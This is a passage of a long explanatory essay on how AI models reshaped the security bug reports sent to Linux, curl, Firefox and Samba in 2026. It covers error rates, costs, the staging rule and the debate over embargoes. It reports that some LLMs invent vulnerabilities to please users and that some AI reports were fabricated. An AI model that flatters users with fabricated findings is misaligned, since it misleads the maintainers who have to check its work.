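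Testing also makes weaker models more useful, because people can run them repeatedly and keep only the findings that pass. A model that finds a bug in 8% of runs is almost certain to find it at least once in 100 independent runs. At 3% the chance is still about 95%. o3 and Sonnet 3.7 then differ mostly in how much it costs to find the bug. Sonnet 3.5 didn't find it in 100 runs and might never have.

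According to *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, Mozilla once had models such as GPT-4 and Sonnet 3.5 read risky code in its Firefox browser, but they produced too many false positives for large-scale use. In early 2026 Mozilla built a harness, the software that gives a model files, tools and instructions. The harness let the model write and run tests, so the model could dismiss what Mozilla called "unreproducible speculation". Firefox received 20 to 30 security fixes a month throughout 2025. The number rose to between 60 and 70 in February and March 2026 and to 423 in April.

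Mozilla's engineers credited both more capable models and their own improved techniques. They changed both at the same time, so their results don't show how much each contributed. Much of the April figure also comes from Mythos Preview, which found 271 of the bugs, so the figure is weak evidence of what was possible before the interview.

The curl project's experience suggests that testing may not be the only reason reports improved. ZeroPath, which produced most of Joshua Rogers's long lists in autumn 2025, analysed the source code without building it, so it presumably did not run it either. Yet Stenberg found remarkably few complete false positives, even though his team already checks curl with several other analysers. A good tool that only reads code could apparently avoid most baseless reports, but maintainers still had a lot of sorting to do, since only about a quarter of the first list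 led to fixes.

Some systems try to check findings by having agents argue about them. Cloudflare, which runs a large network for websites, has used agents that try to disprove each finding, followed by a fresh agent that compares the remaining findings with the source code. Teleport, which makes access-control software, tried something similar with agents acting as sceptic, defender and judge. That system did no better than a person pointing an LLM at a component with a simple prompt, and it generated a lot of noise. Agents that only discuss the same code may all misread it in the same way, while a crash gives them new information.

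Agents that could confirm bugs also existed before early 2026. DARPA, the US military's research agency, held a competition in August 2025 where AI systems found planted vulnerabilities without human help, and Google's Big Sleep reported its curl bug the same month. According to Red Hat, a company that distributes Linux, an autonomous system from Aisle found vulnerabilities in curl and in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in late 2025 and early 2026.

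Carlini and colleagues emphasised that Opus 4.6 found serious bugs with standard tools, no special instructions and no purpose-built harness. If that is right, an ordinary user with an ordinary agent could now do roughly what had required a specialist team six months earlier. This would explain why good reports reached Kroah-Hartman from so many places at once, which neither a better model nor better testing would have caused alone.

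### More people searching, at lower cost

Making it easier to search for bugs should bring more reports from more people, but it gives no reason to expect better ones. In 2025 it mostly brought slop. In slides from early 2026, Stenberg estimated that 30 to 70% of curl's submissions were slop, though he said the exact rate was hard to assess. He blamed AI for making abuse "easy and cheap".

More people were certainly searching by March 2026. In the comment that Willison (2026) copied, Tarreau wrote that duplicate reports of a bug from different people now arrived daily, which had never happened before. Nearly all of the surge must have come from people other than Carlini, who may be the best-known finder of kernel bugs with AI. Lynch could trace only five bugs to him by early April, about as many reports as the kernel security list was receiving on a quiet day.

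In his August 2026 slides, Kroah-Hartman gave an example of what a large search might cost. Somebody had analysed 200 targets in three days, running 11 sessions at once, and had spent $10,000 on tokens, the small units of text by which AI companies charge. The search produced 108 verified critical findings, at a cost of $50 per target and about $93 per finding. If all the sessions ran around the clock, each target took about four hours of one session's time.

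The case study is only an anecdote. Kroah-Hartman attributed it to "someone", in quotation marks, and in his slides he did not identify the targets, the model, or the person who verified the findings. The price of the search also excludes wages. If a specialist paid $100 an hour needed two hours to verify each finding, verification would cost about twice as much as the search.

In Anthropic's work on Firefox, Ben Asher and colleagues spent about $4,000 trying to turn the bugs they had found into working attacks and succeeded twice, or about $2,000 per working attack. They said finding a bug was about ten times cheaper, which would make it around $200. Their figure is vague and their company sells the model, but the comparison makes $93 look believable.

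AI companies may also be charging less than their services cost to run. Someone in the March conversation with hanno wondered whether people would still send these reports if they had to pay the real cost. If the price in the example were ten times higher, a finding would cost about $930, still less than curl's average reward of about $1,100. A hobbyist would probably stop, since the kernel security team offers no reward. A company that depends on Linux or an attacker might well continue.

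### Reporters who check before sending

As early as January 2024, in a passage Willison quoted, Stenberg suspected that adding an "ever so tiny (intelligent) human check" would make AI tools much more useful. If more people have since begun doing this, their reports should include working reproducers, and they should be holding back many unverified findings.

According to Anthropic's *ANT-2026-M3T0RBQ8 · torvalds/linux*, the company's public record of the 2003 bug, the kernel developers received Carlini's report on 22 February 2026, acknowledged it the same day and released a fix on 15 March. Carlini wrote that he had found the bug with an LLM but had validated it and written the email himself, and that any mistakes were his. Lynch reported that Carlini said in his talk that he had several hundred more kernel crashes, which he had not sent because he had not had time to check them and refused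 to send the maintainers "potential slop".

Anthropic's researchers were equally careful with Firefox at first. After twenty minutes, Claude Opus 4.6 reported a memory error in the browser's JavaScript engine, the part that runs code from websites. Three people confirmed the bug before they reported it with a proposed patch. By then Claude had found fifty more inputs that crashed the browser. Mozilla's engineers looked at a few more checked reports and then asked Anthropic to send everything in bulk, without validating each finding. They told the researchers they trusted the reports because they included small test cases, detailed demonstrations of each bug and proposed patches.

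Ben Asher and colleagues scanned nearly 6,000 files and sent Mozilla 112 reports. The Hacker News (2026) dated the work to two weeks in January, before Opus 4.6 was released, although Mozilla's engineers recalled receiving the first reports in February. Twenty-two of the bugs were vulnerabilities, of which Mozilla rated 14 high severity, 7 moderate and 1 low. Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) reported that Mozilla had fixed more than 100 bugs in total.

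If each fix answered a separate report, about nine in ten reports described something worth fixing, but only one in five described a vulnerability. Tarreau likewise said that most kernel reports were correct and that most were about ordinary bugs. The Firefox reports suggest that a human check matters less once a report includes a test that anyone can run. Mozilla could confirm a crash by running the test itself, and it had paid staff to do that, which many open source projects do not.

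The people who sent slop in 2025 probably didn't all become careful over one winter. The kernel developers' instructions can't have persuaded them, because the reports had already improved when Tarreau proposed his rules for AI reports in late April. The requirement for a verified reproducer, which was in the documentation by May according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing*, also came after the improvement.

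The reports could also have improved for two other reasons. The number of reports to the kernel security list had grown several times over, so many of the senders were probably new. If many of them were professionals, the average report would have improved without anyone changing their habits. Also, a careless person may now send a report as good as a careful person's from 2025 if their agent tests its own findings. Human checking therefore explains the quality of particular reports, especially Carlini's, better than it explains the sudden improvement.

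### Pattern matching and local models

Kroah-Hartman values what LLMs find but has a low opinion of how they work. In March, on the day of the interview, somebody asked him in a conversation with hanno whether other tools could have found the same bugs. He guessed not, since none had so far, but he called the method just "fuzzy pattern matching", which he said LLMs were good at. By August he was calling LLMs dumb and "only" pattern matchers.

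LLMs may still be good at finding bugs. In a February post quoted by Willison (2026), the former vulnerability researcher Thomas Ptacek argued that LLMs are unusually well suited to this work because it relies on patterns, there are a great many public examples to learn from, and a test can show whether an idea was right. The Ghostscript bug fits this description, since Claude found it by looking for repeats of an old mistake. The new bug that o3 found in ksmbd fits too. A commenter under Heelan's post said the find was unsurprising because the bug was so similar to the one Heelan had been using as a test.

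A bug in CGIF, a library for GIF images, is harder to explain as pattern matching. CGIF's developers had assumed that compressing an image always makes it smaller. Carlini and colleagues described how Claude worked out that the compression method sometimes makes the data larger, then built an image for which it did. This counts as pattern matching only if the term is broad enough to include most of what a human reviewer does.

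Kroah-Hartman's view of local models, which people run on their own computers, is more relevant to why the reports changed. In his June slides, he said that the open ones were all "good enough" and would find or fix almost all issues. He advised people to worry about the next model when they get it. Phoronix's *gkh_clanker_t1000 & gkh_clanker_2000 Continue Uncovering Linux Kernel Bugs* describes him finding kernel bugs this way, with AI on a desktop computer. He also recommends local models because they keep unpublished information private, so he might prefer them even if they were somewhat worse.

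In July, PentesterLab (2026), which trains security testers, reported a test result that supports him. A local model with a simple harness found a vulnerability every time by going through the code file by file. Almost every model recognised the bug once it reached the right file, so success depended on being able to afford to read every file. The whole review took 120 million tokens, which cost little more than electricity on a local machine but would have been billed on a paid service.

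This seems to conflict with Carlini's finding that models only six months older than Opus 4.6 missed most of the bugs it found. But PentesterLab tested whether a model could find one particular bug, while Carlini compared how many bugs each model found across the kernel. A weaker model might find only a small fraction of the kernel's bugs and still produce more reports than the maintainers can handle. So "good enough" is a reasonable description of local models, but Carlini's comparison, though it lacks numbers, makes "almost all issues" doubtful.

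Kroah-Hartman's view is also consistent with new commercial models having started the surge. Those models may have become good enough over the winter, and local models by the spring or summer. He made his statements about local models in June and August, and there is no comparable evidence that they were good enough in February, so they probably did not start the surge. But if he is right about local models now, the reports would keep coming even if the AI companies released nothing new.

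## How often the tools are wrong

The amount of work these reports create for kernel developers depends on how often they are wrong. A report can be wrong in three ways. The bug may not exist, it may exist but come with a bad fix, or it may exist but not be a security bug. In the third case, the sender has asked for urgent, private treatment of something that could have gone to a public mailing list.

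A tool can do well on one of these and badly on another, because each takes different knowledge. Reading the code or running a test usually settles whether a bug exists. A developer judging a fix has to know what the code is supposed to do, including in situations the report doesn't cover. Judging whether a bug matters for security requires knowing who could trigger it and what that person could already do, much of which isn't in the code. An error rate for AI bug reports therefore means little unless the reader knows which kinds of mistakes it includes.

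Most of the complaints in 2025 were about reports of nonexistent bugs, and developers were still receiving such reports in the summer of 2026. According to *Linus Torvalds Spent Years Dismissing AI, Only to Vouch for It*, an article on the Linux news site It's FOSS, Torvalds said at a conference in Mumbai that July that it could take hours to tell a fabricated bug report from a real one, because often nothing shows that a report is fabricated until somebody digs into the code and finds no bug. A single crash proves that a bug exists, but a test that doesn't produce a crash may have been the wrong test, so the developer keeps looking.

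Some prompts may encourage false reports. In his August slides, Kroah-Hartman gives a complete command for using an LLM to find a problem. It tells the LLM that it is playing in a CTF (capture the flag, a hacking contest in which players look for planted flaws) and asks for the most serious vulnerability. This implies that there is one. A few slides later he warns that LLMs "want to please you", and an LLM that tends to agree with its user will sometimes report a vulnerability where none exists. In most of Heelan's runs, o3 made the opposite mistake and missed a real bug.

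### Sixty problems from one prompt

In the March interview, Kroah-Hartman said he had tried "a really stupid prompt" and the LLM had returned 60 problems, each with a fix. In the passage PC Gamer quotes, he said two-thirds of the patches were right. The others were wrong, but he said even those pointed to "a relatively real problem".

That makes about 40 good patches and about 20 bad ones. By Kroah-Hartman's account, nearly all of the 60 bugs were real. In Heelan's test, less than a year earlier, most of o3's reports were false alarms. But Heelan was looking for one type of vulnerability in a small piece of code, while Kroah-Hartman seems to have accepted problems of any kind, and a large C program has many small ones.

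The word "relatively" is also ambiguous. It could describe a real bug that the LLM had misunderstood, or code that is confusing but harmless. If six of the 20 were harmless, one report in ten described no bug.

Kroah-Hartman did not name the model or the code he gave it, or say whether he ran the patches or only read them. An experienced maintainer can often tell by reading that a patch is wrong, but it is much harder to confirm by reading alone that one is right, so the 40 he judged correct may include some that would have failed a test. He also did not say how many of the 60 bugs an attacker could have used. He described a single run, and the same prompt would probably have produced a somewhat different list the next time.

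An LLM can find a real bug and then fail to fix it, even though the fix is often only a line or two. In an invented example, a driver copies a name from a device into a 64-byte buffer without checking its length, and the LLM adds a check that rejects names longer than 64 characters. The reproducer, which sends a name of 1,000 characters, no longer crashes the machine, so the fix appears to work. But C marks the end of a piece of text with an extra byte, so a smaller bug remains: a name of exactly 64 characters still writes one byte too far. A limit of 32 characters would remove the overflow, but it would be harmful because devices with longer names that worked before would stop working.

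The 20 bad patches caused Kroah-Hartman little trouble, since he had asked for them, could recognise them and could use them as pointers to problems worth fixing. They would have caused more if somebody without his experience had sent all 60 to the kernel's maintainers. Nobody would have known which were bad, so the maintainers would have had to review every patch with the same care.

### The clanker

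Soon after the interview, Kroah-Hartman began sending in his own fixes for bugs he had found with new tools. On 6 April 2026 he posted three for ksmbd, the file server in which Heelan had found his bugs, and two for the kernel's SMB client, which lets a Linux machine use files on another computer through a file-sharing protocol best known from Windows. In the email with the server fixes, Kroah-Hartman (2026), in *[PATCH 0/3] ksmbd* explained that he had been trying "some new fuzzing tools" on this code because it was easy to set up and test with virtual machines. He wrote that he might have found some minor problems that an "untrusted" client could cause.

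All three are small mistakes that a careful reader could have caught. When a client asks about a file's extended attributes, which are named labels attached to the file, the request includes the length of the name, and the server used that length without checking it. The server also read the third number in a user's identifier without checking that the identifier had three. The last bug was a memory leak. If decoding a login message failed at a certain point, the server never released the memory it had set aside, so a client that repeated the failure could presumably use up more and more memory. The three patches add nine lines of code and remove two.

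One of the client fixes resembles the invented example. The code did check whether the data fitted, but the check was off by eight bytes. In the email for the client fixes, Kroah-Hartman (2026), in *[PATCH 0/2] smb* used the same text as for the server, including the "untrusted" client, although in client code the danger would come from an untrusted server.

Kroah-Hartman included a warning in both emails. He wrote that the patches had passed his "very limited testing" but added "please don't trust them at all", and he asked the maintainers to verify that he wasn't "just making this all up". Namjae Jeon accepted the three server fixes, and Paulo Alcantara of Red Hat approved the two client fixes. Another SMB developer passed on comments from Sashiko, an AI review system that also makes mistakes. Kroah-Hartman thought the comments were about other problems to address in the future, not faults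 in his patches.

If each patch had only a two-in-three chance of being right, all five would be right about 13% of the time. A maintainer's approval doesn't prove that a patch is right, and five patches is a very small sample. Still, the result suggests that Kroah-Hartman had removed or fixed some bad patches before anyone else saw them.

Later patches carried the line "Assisted-by: gregkh_clanker_t1000" ("clanker" is slang for a robot), and people began to guess who or what that was. In late April Kroah-Hartman answered them with a photograph of a small desktop computer. Several people asked which model it ran, but he didn't tell them in that conversation. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel's ‘second-in-command’ uses local AI bot to hunt bugs* identified the computer as a Framework Desktop, which can have up to 128 GB of memory shared between its processor and graphics. That is enough to run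 a fairly large language model without sending anything to an AI company.

According to Tom's Hardware, nearly two dozen patches tagged with the clanker's name had gone into the mainline kernel since 7 April. They fixed bugs in the code for sound, keyboards, mice, graphics cards and SMB, among other things. It's FOSS's *Is a Clanker Being Used to Carry Out AI Fuzzing* also reported patches for USB, WiFi and networking in the "clanker" branch of Kroah-Hartman's kernel tree. It's FOSS's *While Torvalds Makes Peace With AI in Linux* reported that other contributors were sending in patches with the same tag by August.

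These patches show that an experienced maintainer can find real bugs with a local model, but not how often the model is wrong. Measuring that would require Kroah-Hartman to publish how many of its suggestions he threw away. It is also unclear who wrote the fixes. Tom's Hardware stated that the tool only finds bugs and that Kroah-Hartman writes the fixes himself, but gave no source. It's FOSS thought so too, but added "if that's the case". The "Assisted-by" label could apply either way. The LLM had written the patches in the March experiment, and his August slides include a bug-fixing command with "Fix this code" as its entire prompt, so he was evidently willing to let LLMs try writing fixes.

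### A quarter or a third

Kroah-Hartman gave three more error rates over the summer. In his August slides he wrote that even the "best" models (his quotation marks) were wrong a quarter of the time, citing an email he had sent to a kernel mailing list on 14 July. On 26 July he told a contributor that on average only two-thirds of the patches LLMs create are "proper". On 3 August he wrote that even with the best current and next-generation tools, at least a third of the results were "flat out wrong or harmful". Linux Pro Magazine's *The Linux Kernel Dev Staging Area Now Rejects AI-Generated Patches* (2026) also quotes that line.

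| When he gave the figure | Share wrong | What he was judging |
|---|---|---|
| March interview | About a third | 60 patches from one prompt of his own |
| August slides, citing an email of 14 July | A quarter | The "best" models, at an unspecified task |
| 26 July | About a third | LLM patches, on average |
| 3 August | At least a third | Results from tools that find suspected security issues |

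Kroah-Hartman's figures don't reliably show whether the tools improved. Comparing March with the August slides suggests that they did, but comparing March with 3 August suggests that they stayed the same or got slightly worse. The last three figures come from within a few weeks of one another, when the tools can hardly have changed much, so the differences between them probably reflect what he was judging and how loosely he was rounding.

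The figures can all be right at once. Suppose an LLM is right about the bug 90% of the time and, when it is, writes a good patch 75% of the time. A quarter of those patches would be wrong, but about a third of all results would have a mistake in either the bug or the patch, because both would be right only 67.5% of the time (90% of 75%). These percentages are invented, but Kroah-Hartman's remarks don't rule out similar ones.

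The patches also reached him in different ways. In March he saw everything the LLM produced, while in July, as a maintainer, he saw patches that other people had chosen to send him, presumably after discarding some. Careful selection should have made the July patches better, yet he gave about the same error rate. The senders may have checked very little, or he may have applied a stricter standard to patches he might have to maintain for years. He may also have meant more than working code by "proper".

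The email of 26 July was about three patches for the usbio driver, meant to fix two out-of-bounds memory accesses and a hang. The contributor did not mention using an LLM at first. He then explained that it had searched the code around an earlier fix for similar mistakes, found the three bugs, and written both the patches and their descriptions. He had built the code, reviewed the results and decided what to send. He now credited Claude Opus 5. Kroah-Hartman replied that the LLM had done "all" the work and that nobody could rely on its being correct. After an initial look at the first patch, he thought the two-in-three odds were "still in play". At those odds, the chance that all three patches are right is only about 30%, if they are independent.

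Even if Kroah-Hartman had counted the same thing each time, 60 patches would be too few to show that the error rate had fallen from a third to a quarter. With 40 good patches out of 60, the model's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 54% to 77%, which includes 75%. To have a good chance of detecting such an improvement, he would need to judge more than 450 patches from the older model and as many from the newer one, on the same code and by the same standard. Heelan held the code and the task constant when he compared how well different models found bugs, but none of these four remarks about errors comes from a test like that.

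When Kroah-Hartman mentioned "next generation" tools, he may have had early access to unreleased models, or he may have been predicting. If he was predicting, the remark deserves less weight than his account of patches he had already seen, because better tools had surprised him only a few months before.

The four figures are more useful as a rough range. In March, July and August, Kroah-Hartman, an experienced reviewer, said that between a quarter and somewhat more than a third of the tools' output was bad. By his estimates, the tools were still often wrong, but their output was better than the slop of 2025, and he was still using them himself.

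### LLM patches in staging

Kroah-Hartman gave the figure of "at least 1/3" in an email announcing a rule for staging, the part of the kernel for drivers that are not yet up to standard. According to It's FOSS, he was reacting to what he called an "onslaught" of LLM patches. In a short post under his username, gregkh (2026), he summarised the rule as "not allowed, except for security bugs" whose fix the sender has tested on the hardware the driver controls.

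In mid-July, for example, a contributor had sent 61 patches at once for rtl8723bs, a staging driver. In the discussion, *[PATCH 00/61] staging* (2026), he apologised for the messy submission and explained that he had used an LLM to think of ways to reorganise the code, draft some of the longer descriptions and help replace one of the driver's custom functions. He said he had done the standard cleanups by hand. Kroah-Hartman replied that in that case the contributor should have declared the LLM in the patches. If a third of such a series were wrong, a maintainer would have to find about 20 bad patches among the 61.

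But the main reason for the rule is that Kroah-Hartman keeps staging partly as a place where new developers can learn how to prepare a patch, send it and respond to criticism. That reason would apply even to an LLM that never made a mistake. In the announcement, quoted by Linux Pro Magazine, he wrote that staging is full of easy cleanups and that anyone who uses an LLM for them is "EXPLICITLY defeating the whole purpose of it existing in the first place". The kernel developers could have cleaned up most of the coding style in staging with automated tools long ago, but they chose to leave it so that newcomers would have something simple to practise on.

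The exception for security fixes does account for errors. A driver translates between the kernel and a particular device. A driver patch can look sensible and compile but still send the device a command it cannot handle, and only a test on the device will reveal that. So a sender who relies on the exception must have run the patch on the actual hardware and must describe how. Many people can ask an LLM for a patch, but far fewer own the device, so the exception should let in only a small number of patches.

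In the replies, somebody asked what would stop people from sending LLM-written patches until one got past Kroah-Hartman. He answered that it was "very obvious" when a newcomer was using an LLM. This is more plausible than it would be for bug reports in general, because the staging rule only requires him to work out whether an LLM wrote the patch. Style is decent evidence of that, but it doesn't show whether a reported bug is real. Still, he can't know how many LLM patches he has missed. The person who had asked replied that people would keep trying unless there were penalties, such as automatically rejecting a sender's later patches until the sender had regained the maintainers' trust.

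Someone else suggested banning LLM patches from the whole kernel. Kroah-Hartman's rule is narrower, and he could hardly have supported a full ban while submitting patches with the clanker's help.

### Real bugs that are not security bugs

Most of the bugs reported to the kernel security team in spring 2026 were ordinary bugs, as Tarreau had complained in April, and only about one in five of Anthropic's Firefox reports described a vulnerability. If the same proportion held for Kroah-Hartman's 60 problems, about 12 would be vulnerabilities, and about eight of those would have a correct patch. This is only an illustration, since Firefox and the kernel are very different programs, but it shows that ready-made security fixes can be far fewer than the problems an LLM lists.

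One cause of the mislabelling was that the kernel's threat model was mostly unwritten, so neither the senders nor their tools could use it. On 9 May, Tarreau (2026), in *[PATCH v3 1/3] Documentation*, posted the third version of a document describing the threat model. Kroah-Hartman had helped to suggest the document and had reviewed it. The new security documentation was on the kernel's website before the end of May, according to GamingOnLinux (2026).

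The document starts with what the kernel guarantees on common hardware with its default settings. Users can keep their files, memory and communications private from other users. Someone without the necessary capability cannot change the network configuration, watch other people's programs or crash the machine. (Linux divides root's authority into separate capabilities, such as CAP_NET_ADMIN for configuring networks.) A bug that lets someone violate one of these guarantees is a security bug. By this standard, the ksmbd problems at least deserved a close look, because a network client could trigger them without any authority over the server.

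Tarreau then listed the kinds of bug that do not count as vulnerabilities. One is anything that root does, such as crashing the kernel by writing to a device only root can write to. An LLM may supply a reproducer that works every time, but the crash is no more a vulnerability than root's ability to load modules.

User namespaces make it harder to decide whether a bug that requires root is a vulnerability. A user namespace is a compartment in which an ordinary user has every capability, with limits on what those capabilities can affect outside it. If the user can reach the faulty code from inside the compartment and crash the whole machine, the bug is a vulnerability. The same bug may therefore be a vulnerability on one system but not on another, depending on whether the administrator allows user namespaces, and a tool that reads only the code cannot check that setting. In his slides, Kroah-Hartman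 advises administrators not to give CAP_NET_ADMIN to users they don't trust, which would keep attackers from reaching many bugs in the networking code.

Crafted file system images are another exclusion. A file system image holds the contents of a disk, including the tables that record where each file is. If someone deliberately corrupts those tables, a missing check in the kernel may lead to a memory error when the machine mounts the image (makes its files available). LLMs are well suited to finding such bugs, because a lot of code reads these tables and a test needs only a file. But the developers generally treat these as ordinary bugs, because they assume that the administrator controls the disks. They make an exception for file systems whose documentation specifically describes them as hardened against untrusted disks.

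This exclusion is easier to defend for a server than for a laptop. Many desktop systems mount USB sticks automatically, and the user may not know who prepared the stick. Attacks that need physical access to the machine are also mostly out of scope. The document partly addresses the USB risk by leaving distributors to set their own threat models and defaults. A distributor that turns on automatic mounting might therefore have to worry about bugs that the kernel's developers handle as routine.

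Other exclusions depend on how much effort an attack takes. Tarreau gives the example of someone building a complete keyboard emulator to get seven bytes of leftover memory. The leak is real, but no sensible attacker would go to that trouble for it. Bugs that need a fake USB device are also out of scope. Some of the clanker's patches for USB devices and keyboards may address bugs of this sort, but that is no reason to reject them.

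Drivers in staging are also on the list, so under the threat model a bug in one is not a security bug. Yet Kroah-Hartman's August rule makes an exception for security bugs in those drivers. He probably used the term more loosely there, to mean memory errors and similar faults that would be dangerous in a finished driver.

A written threat model should reduce the number of mislabelled reports, particularly since the new rules for AI-assisted reports tell people to have their tools read it. An LLM can easily apply the exclusion for staging by checking where the file is. It will find it harder to exclude attacks that need an "unrealistic" number of attempts or cost far more than the attacker could gain, since two experienced developers might disagree about either.

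Boccassi, the systemd developer, had blamed this kind of mistake on LLMs' failure to understand nontrivial security models. In the same March conversation, hanno replied that people have the same problem. He wrote that spotting a bug is often easier than deciding whether it is a security bug, which is partly a value judgement. He gave the example of a flaw that an attacker can use only in combination with other bugs. People keep arguing about whether such flaws are vulnerabilities and deserve CVEs, he added, because nobody can clearly define a vulnerability.

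In May the kernel developers answered hanno's example by saying that a bug is a weakness, not a vulnerability, if an attacker can use it only after breaking one of the kernel's guarantees. But the CVE team deliberately uses a lower threshold. Kroah-Hartman had written in July 2025 that a CVE was "trivial to get" for anyone who just wanted to fix a real kernel bug. The security team could therefore turn away a report as an ordinary bug, and the fix could still receive a CVE a few weeks later.

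## Duplicate reports and the end of secrecy for AI-found bugs

By spring 2026, some of the best AI reports sent to kernel maintainers described real bugs, sometimes vulnerabilities, that somebody else had already reported. Tarreau wrote at the end of March that duplicates were reaching the kernel security list daily. A duplicate needs no new fix, but a maintainer still has to read it, recognise the bug and answer the sender.

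Duplicate reports also suggest that other people may know about a bug. If two strangers find it in the same week, a third may have found it and not reported it. The kernel developers came to believe there was little point in keeping such bugs secret, and in May they changed their reporting rules.

### The same bug from different people

Jeremy Stanley (2026) asked in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* whether embargoes still made sense for bugs found with LLMs. He posted the question on 28 April to oss-security, a public mailing list about vulnerabilities in open source software. The projects he worked on were getting a seemingly endless stream of such reports. Jacob Bachmeyer replied that Stanley should treat these bugs as already public, because any LLM would give a similar answer to anyone who asked it a similar question.

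Clemens Lang, who works on encryption software at Red Hat, supported this from his own experience, saying that independent groups using LLMs were reporting the same issue to Red Hat while it was still under embargo. The next day, Kroah-Hartman wrote that the kernel was getting duplicates from different groups within the few days it takes to merge a fix. Neither gave numbers.

Douglas Bagnall works on Samba, a file server that uses the same protocol as ksmbd. In May he wrote that people reported "maybe a third" of Samba's valid security bugs more than once. He added that each invalid report had so far been invalid in its own way. That makes sense, because everyone who finds a real bug finds it in the same place, while a tool can report a false one almost anywhere. A second report of the same bug is therefore some evidence that the bug is real.

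If a third of the bugs have more than one finder, then at least half of the reports are about a bug that someone else also reported. Suppose Samba gets reports of 90 real security bugs, 60 of them from one person each and 30 from two. That makes 120 reports, and 60 of them are about the 30 bugs that two people found.

On 6 May, Tarreau wrote that duplicate kernel reports had exploded in number, with up to three reports of the same issue within two days. Two days later, he estimated that the list had received about one duplicate a day over the previous week. In March it had been getting five to ten reports a day. If that was still true in May, 10 to 20% of the reports were duplicates; if the volume had grown, the share was smaller. In the Samba example, 30 of the 120 reports, or 25%, are duplicates.

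These percentages are minimums for how often people find the same bug, because they leave out people who found a bug but never reported it. They may also leave out people who reported a bug after developers had fixed it.

In *Linux 7.1-rc4*, his 17 May announcement of a test version of the kernel, Torvalds (2026) also complained about those late reports. He wrote that the flood of AI reports had made the security list "almost entirely unmanageable", with enormous duplication. He said people were spending all their time forwarding reports to the right maintainers or telling senders that somebody had fixed the bug a week or a month earlier.

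Duplicates accounted for only part of this work, since the team had to process reports of new bugs too. In early April, Tarreau had estimated that 80% of the security team's work was identifying which part of the kernel a report concerned, looking up the maintainers, forwarding the report and replying to the sender. Torvalds also blamed the list's privacy for some of the duplication, because people reporting bugs couldn't see one another's reports. On a public list, a careful reporter can check whether a bug is already there before writing about it.

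### The case against embargoes

Torvalds had made his argument to the other developers on 6 May, in reply to Tarreau's draft definition of a security bug. He wanted a simple rule that any security bug found with AI is public. He meant bugs found with more or less standard tools, and he made an exception for efforts with special hardware or nation-state resources.

The argument starts from the duplicate reports. If one person can find a bug by pointing an ordinary tool at the kernel, others with the same tool can find it too. Tarreau had doubts about the rule but accepted this part. He wrote that when an LLM finds a bug, somebody else very likely will too, because the discovery proves that an LLM can find it.

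Some of those other people will be attackers. In a later message to oss-security, Bachmeyer explained that if the second finder is honest, the project gets a duplicate report, but if the finder is an attacker, people start getting attacked while the project is "carefully maintaining an embargo". Nobody can check how often this happens, because attackers don't send reports. Tarreau thought that criminals were "probably" already using some of the bugs and might have been for weeks or months, but he gave no example. It would be surprising if attackers were not using these tools, but they have not necessarily found every bug that two researchers have found.

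If attackers do know about the bug, an embargo hides it mainly from people who could help. Fewer developers can work on the fix or test it. The kernel's reporting guide warns that a small closed group is less likely to produce the best fix, since its members may not think of every legitimate use of the code. Bachmeyer pointed out that the work of keeping a secret can delay the patch. Torvalds would have liked to go further. He thought security bugs were just bugs, that handling them in private only made them harder to deal with, and that the argument for "responsible disclosure" had mostly been a fiction even before AI.

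Torvalds admitted that the disastrous state of his inbox might have influenced him. Overload is a good reason for a team to change its procedure, but it isn't evidence that attackers already know the bugs. Even if some attackers know about a bug, others don't and could learn about it from a public report. The developers can't show that an embargo protects nobody unless they show that these other attackers don't matter.

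### Objections

Some people doubted that LLMs are so predictable. Peter Gutmann of the University of Auckland found that Claude gave at least partly different answers each time he ran the same query. He wasn't sure whether this made things better or worse.

Whether random answers prevent duplicate reports depends on how hard the bug is to find and how many people are looking. In Heelan's smaller test, o3 found the known bug in 8% of its runs. If 30 other people each made one such run, there is about a 92% chance that at least one of them would find it. In his larger test, o3 found the bug in 1% of runs, which lowers that chance to about 26%. Random answers therefore keep the harder bugs hidden for a while, but not from people who can afford many runs. The variation Gutmann saw may even make duplicates more likely in the long run, because a person who repeats a query and gets new answers ends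 up with a longer list, and two long lists are more likely to overlap.

Tarreau had a related doubt and told Torvalds that the claim was "only 99.9% true". He had found bugs with these tools himself and thought that success depended a lot on the user's skill and even more on luck. Somebody who had worked hard to steer an LLM towards a bug might be the only person who knew about it. Tarreau wanted an exception for such cases, but the developers never added one. He couldn't think how to word it, since most people who reported bugs believed they had done something exceptional.

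ROI AI, a company that appears to sell AI security analysis, said it had seen little evidence of duplicates. It had sent about a dozen reports to one major project, and nobody had yet called any of them invalid or duplicate. Bachmeyer answered that many projects no longer reply to bad AI reports, so the lack of complaints doesn't show that the reports were good. He preferred to trust people who handle the incoming reports. The company's experience could also have been chance, because at the kernel's duplicate rate of 10 to 20%, someone who sends twelve reports has a 7 to 28% chance of sending no duplicates.

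ROI AI also suggested using duplicates to decide which bugs to fix first. Bachmeyer partly agreed, and thought a duplicate could be a signal to drop the embargo and hurry. This suggests keeping each bug private until a second person reports it, a more cautious rule than the one Torvalds wanted. Bugs that only one person had found, about two-thirds of the total at Samba, would stay secret. But the security team would have to keep track of every open report, which was the work it was trying to escape, and it would get no signal if the second finder was an attacker.

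The stronger objections are about what happens after a bug is made public. On the kernel mailing list, Joshua Peisach agreed that in theory anyone could find these bugs, but said they were still hard to find and that announcing one would alert many more people to it. He mentioned Dirty Frag, a kernel vulnerability with its own website, whose details appeared on GitHub while it had no patch or CVE. ROI AI wrote that public reports help attackers and put maintainers under time pressure, while private reports let maintainers work at their own pace.

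Tarreau replied that the haystack no longer offered much protection. He had asked an LLM running on his own computer to look for a certain class of bug in all of the kernel's networking code, and without any hint it had found one that had recently become public. He said that criminals have reasons to search for bugs themselves, but that "script kiddies", who run other people's attacks, do the most damage and need a working program. He therefore insisted that nobody should post reproducers publicly.

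This is a sensible compromise, but LLMs weaken it as well. Bagnall pointed out that they make it easier to write an exploit from a patch or an announcement, so a person with little skill may no longer need the reproducer. He thought this made it more important for everyone to install a fix at the same time, which is the purpose of an embargo.

An incident in early May shows two ways a security flaw can stop being secret. Hyunwoo Kim publicly posted a fix for a flaw in the kernel's networking code and told only a closed list how serious the flaw was, which was normal practice for Linux. Somebody else noticed the fix, worked out what it was for and published the explanation, which ended the embargo. By then, Kuan-Ting Chen had independently reported the same flaw, nine hours after Kim did.

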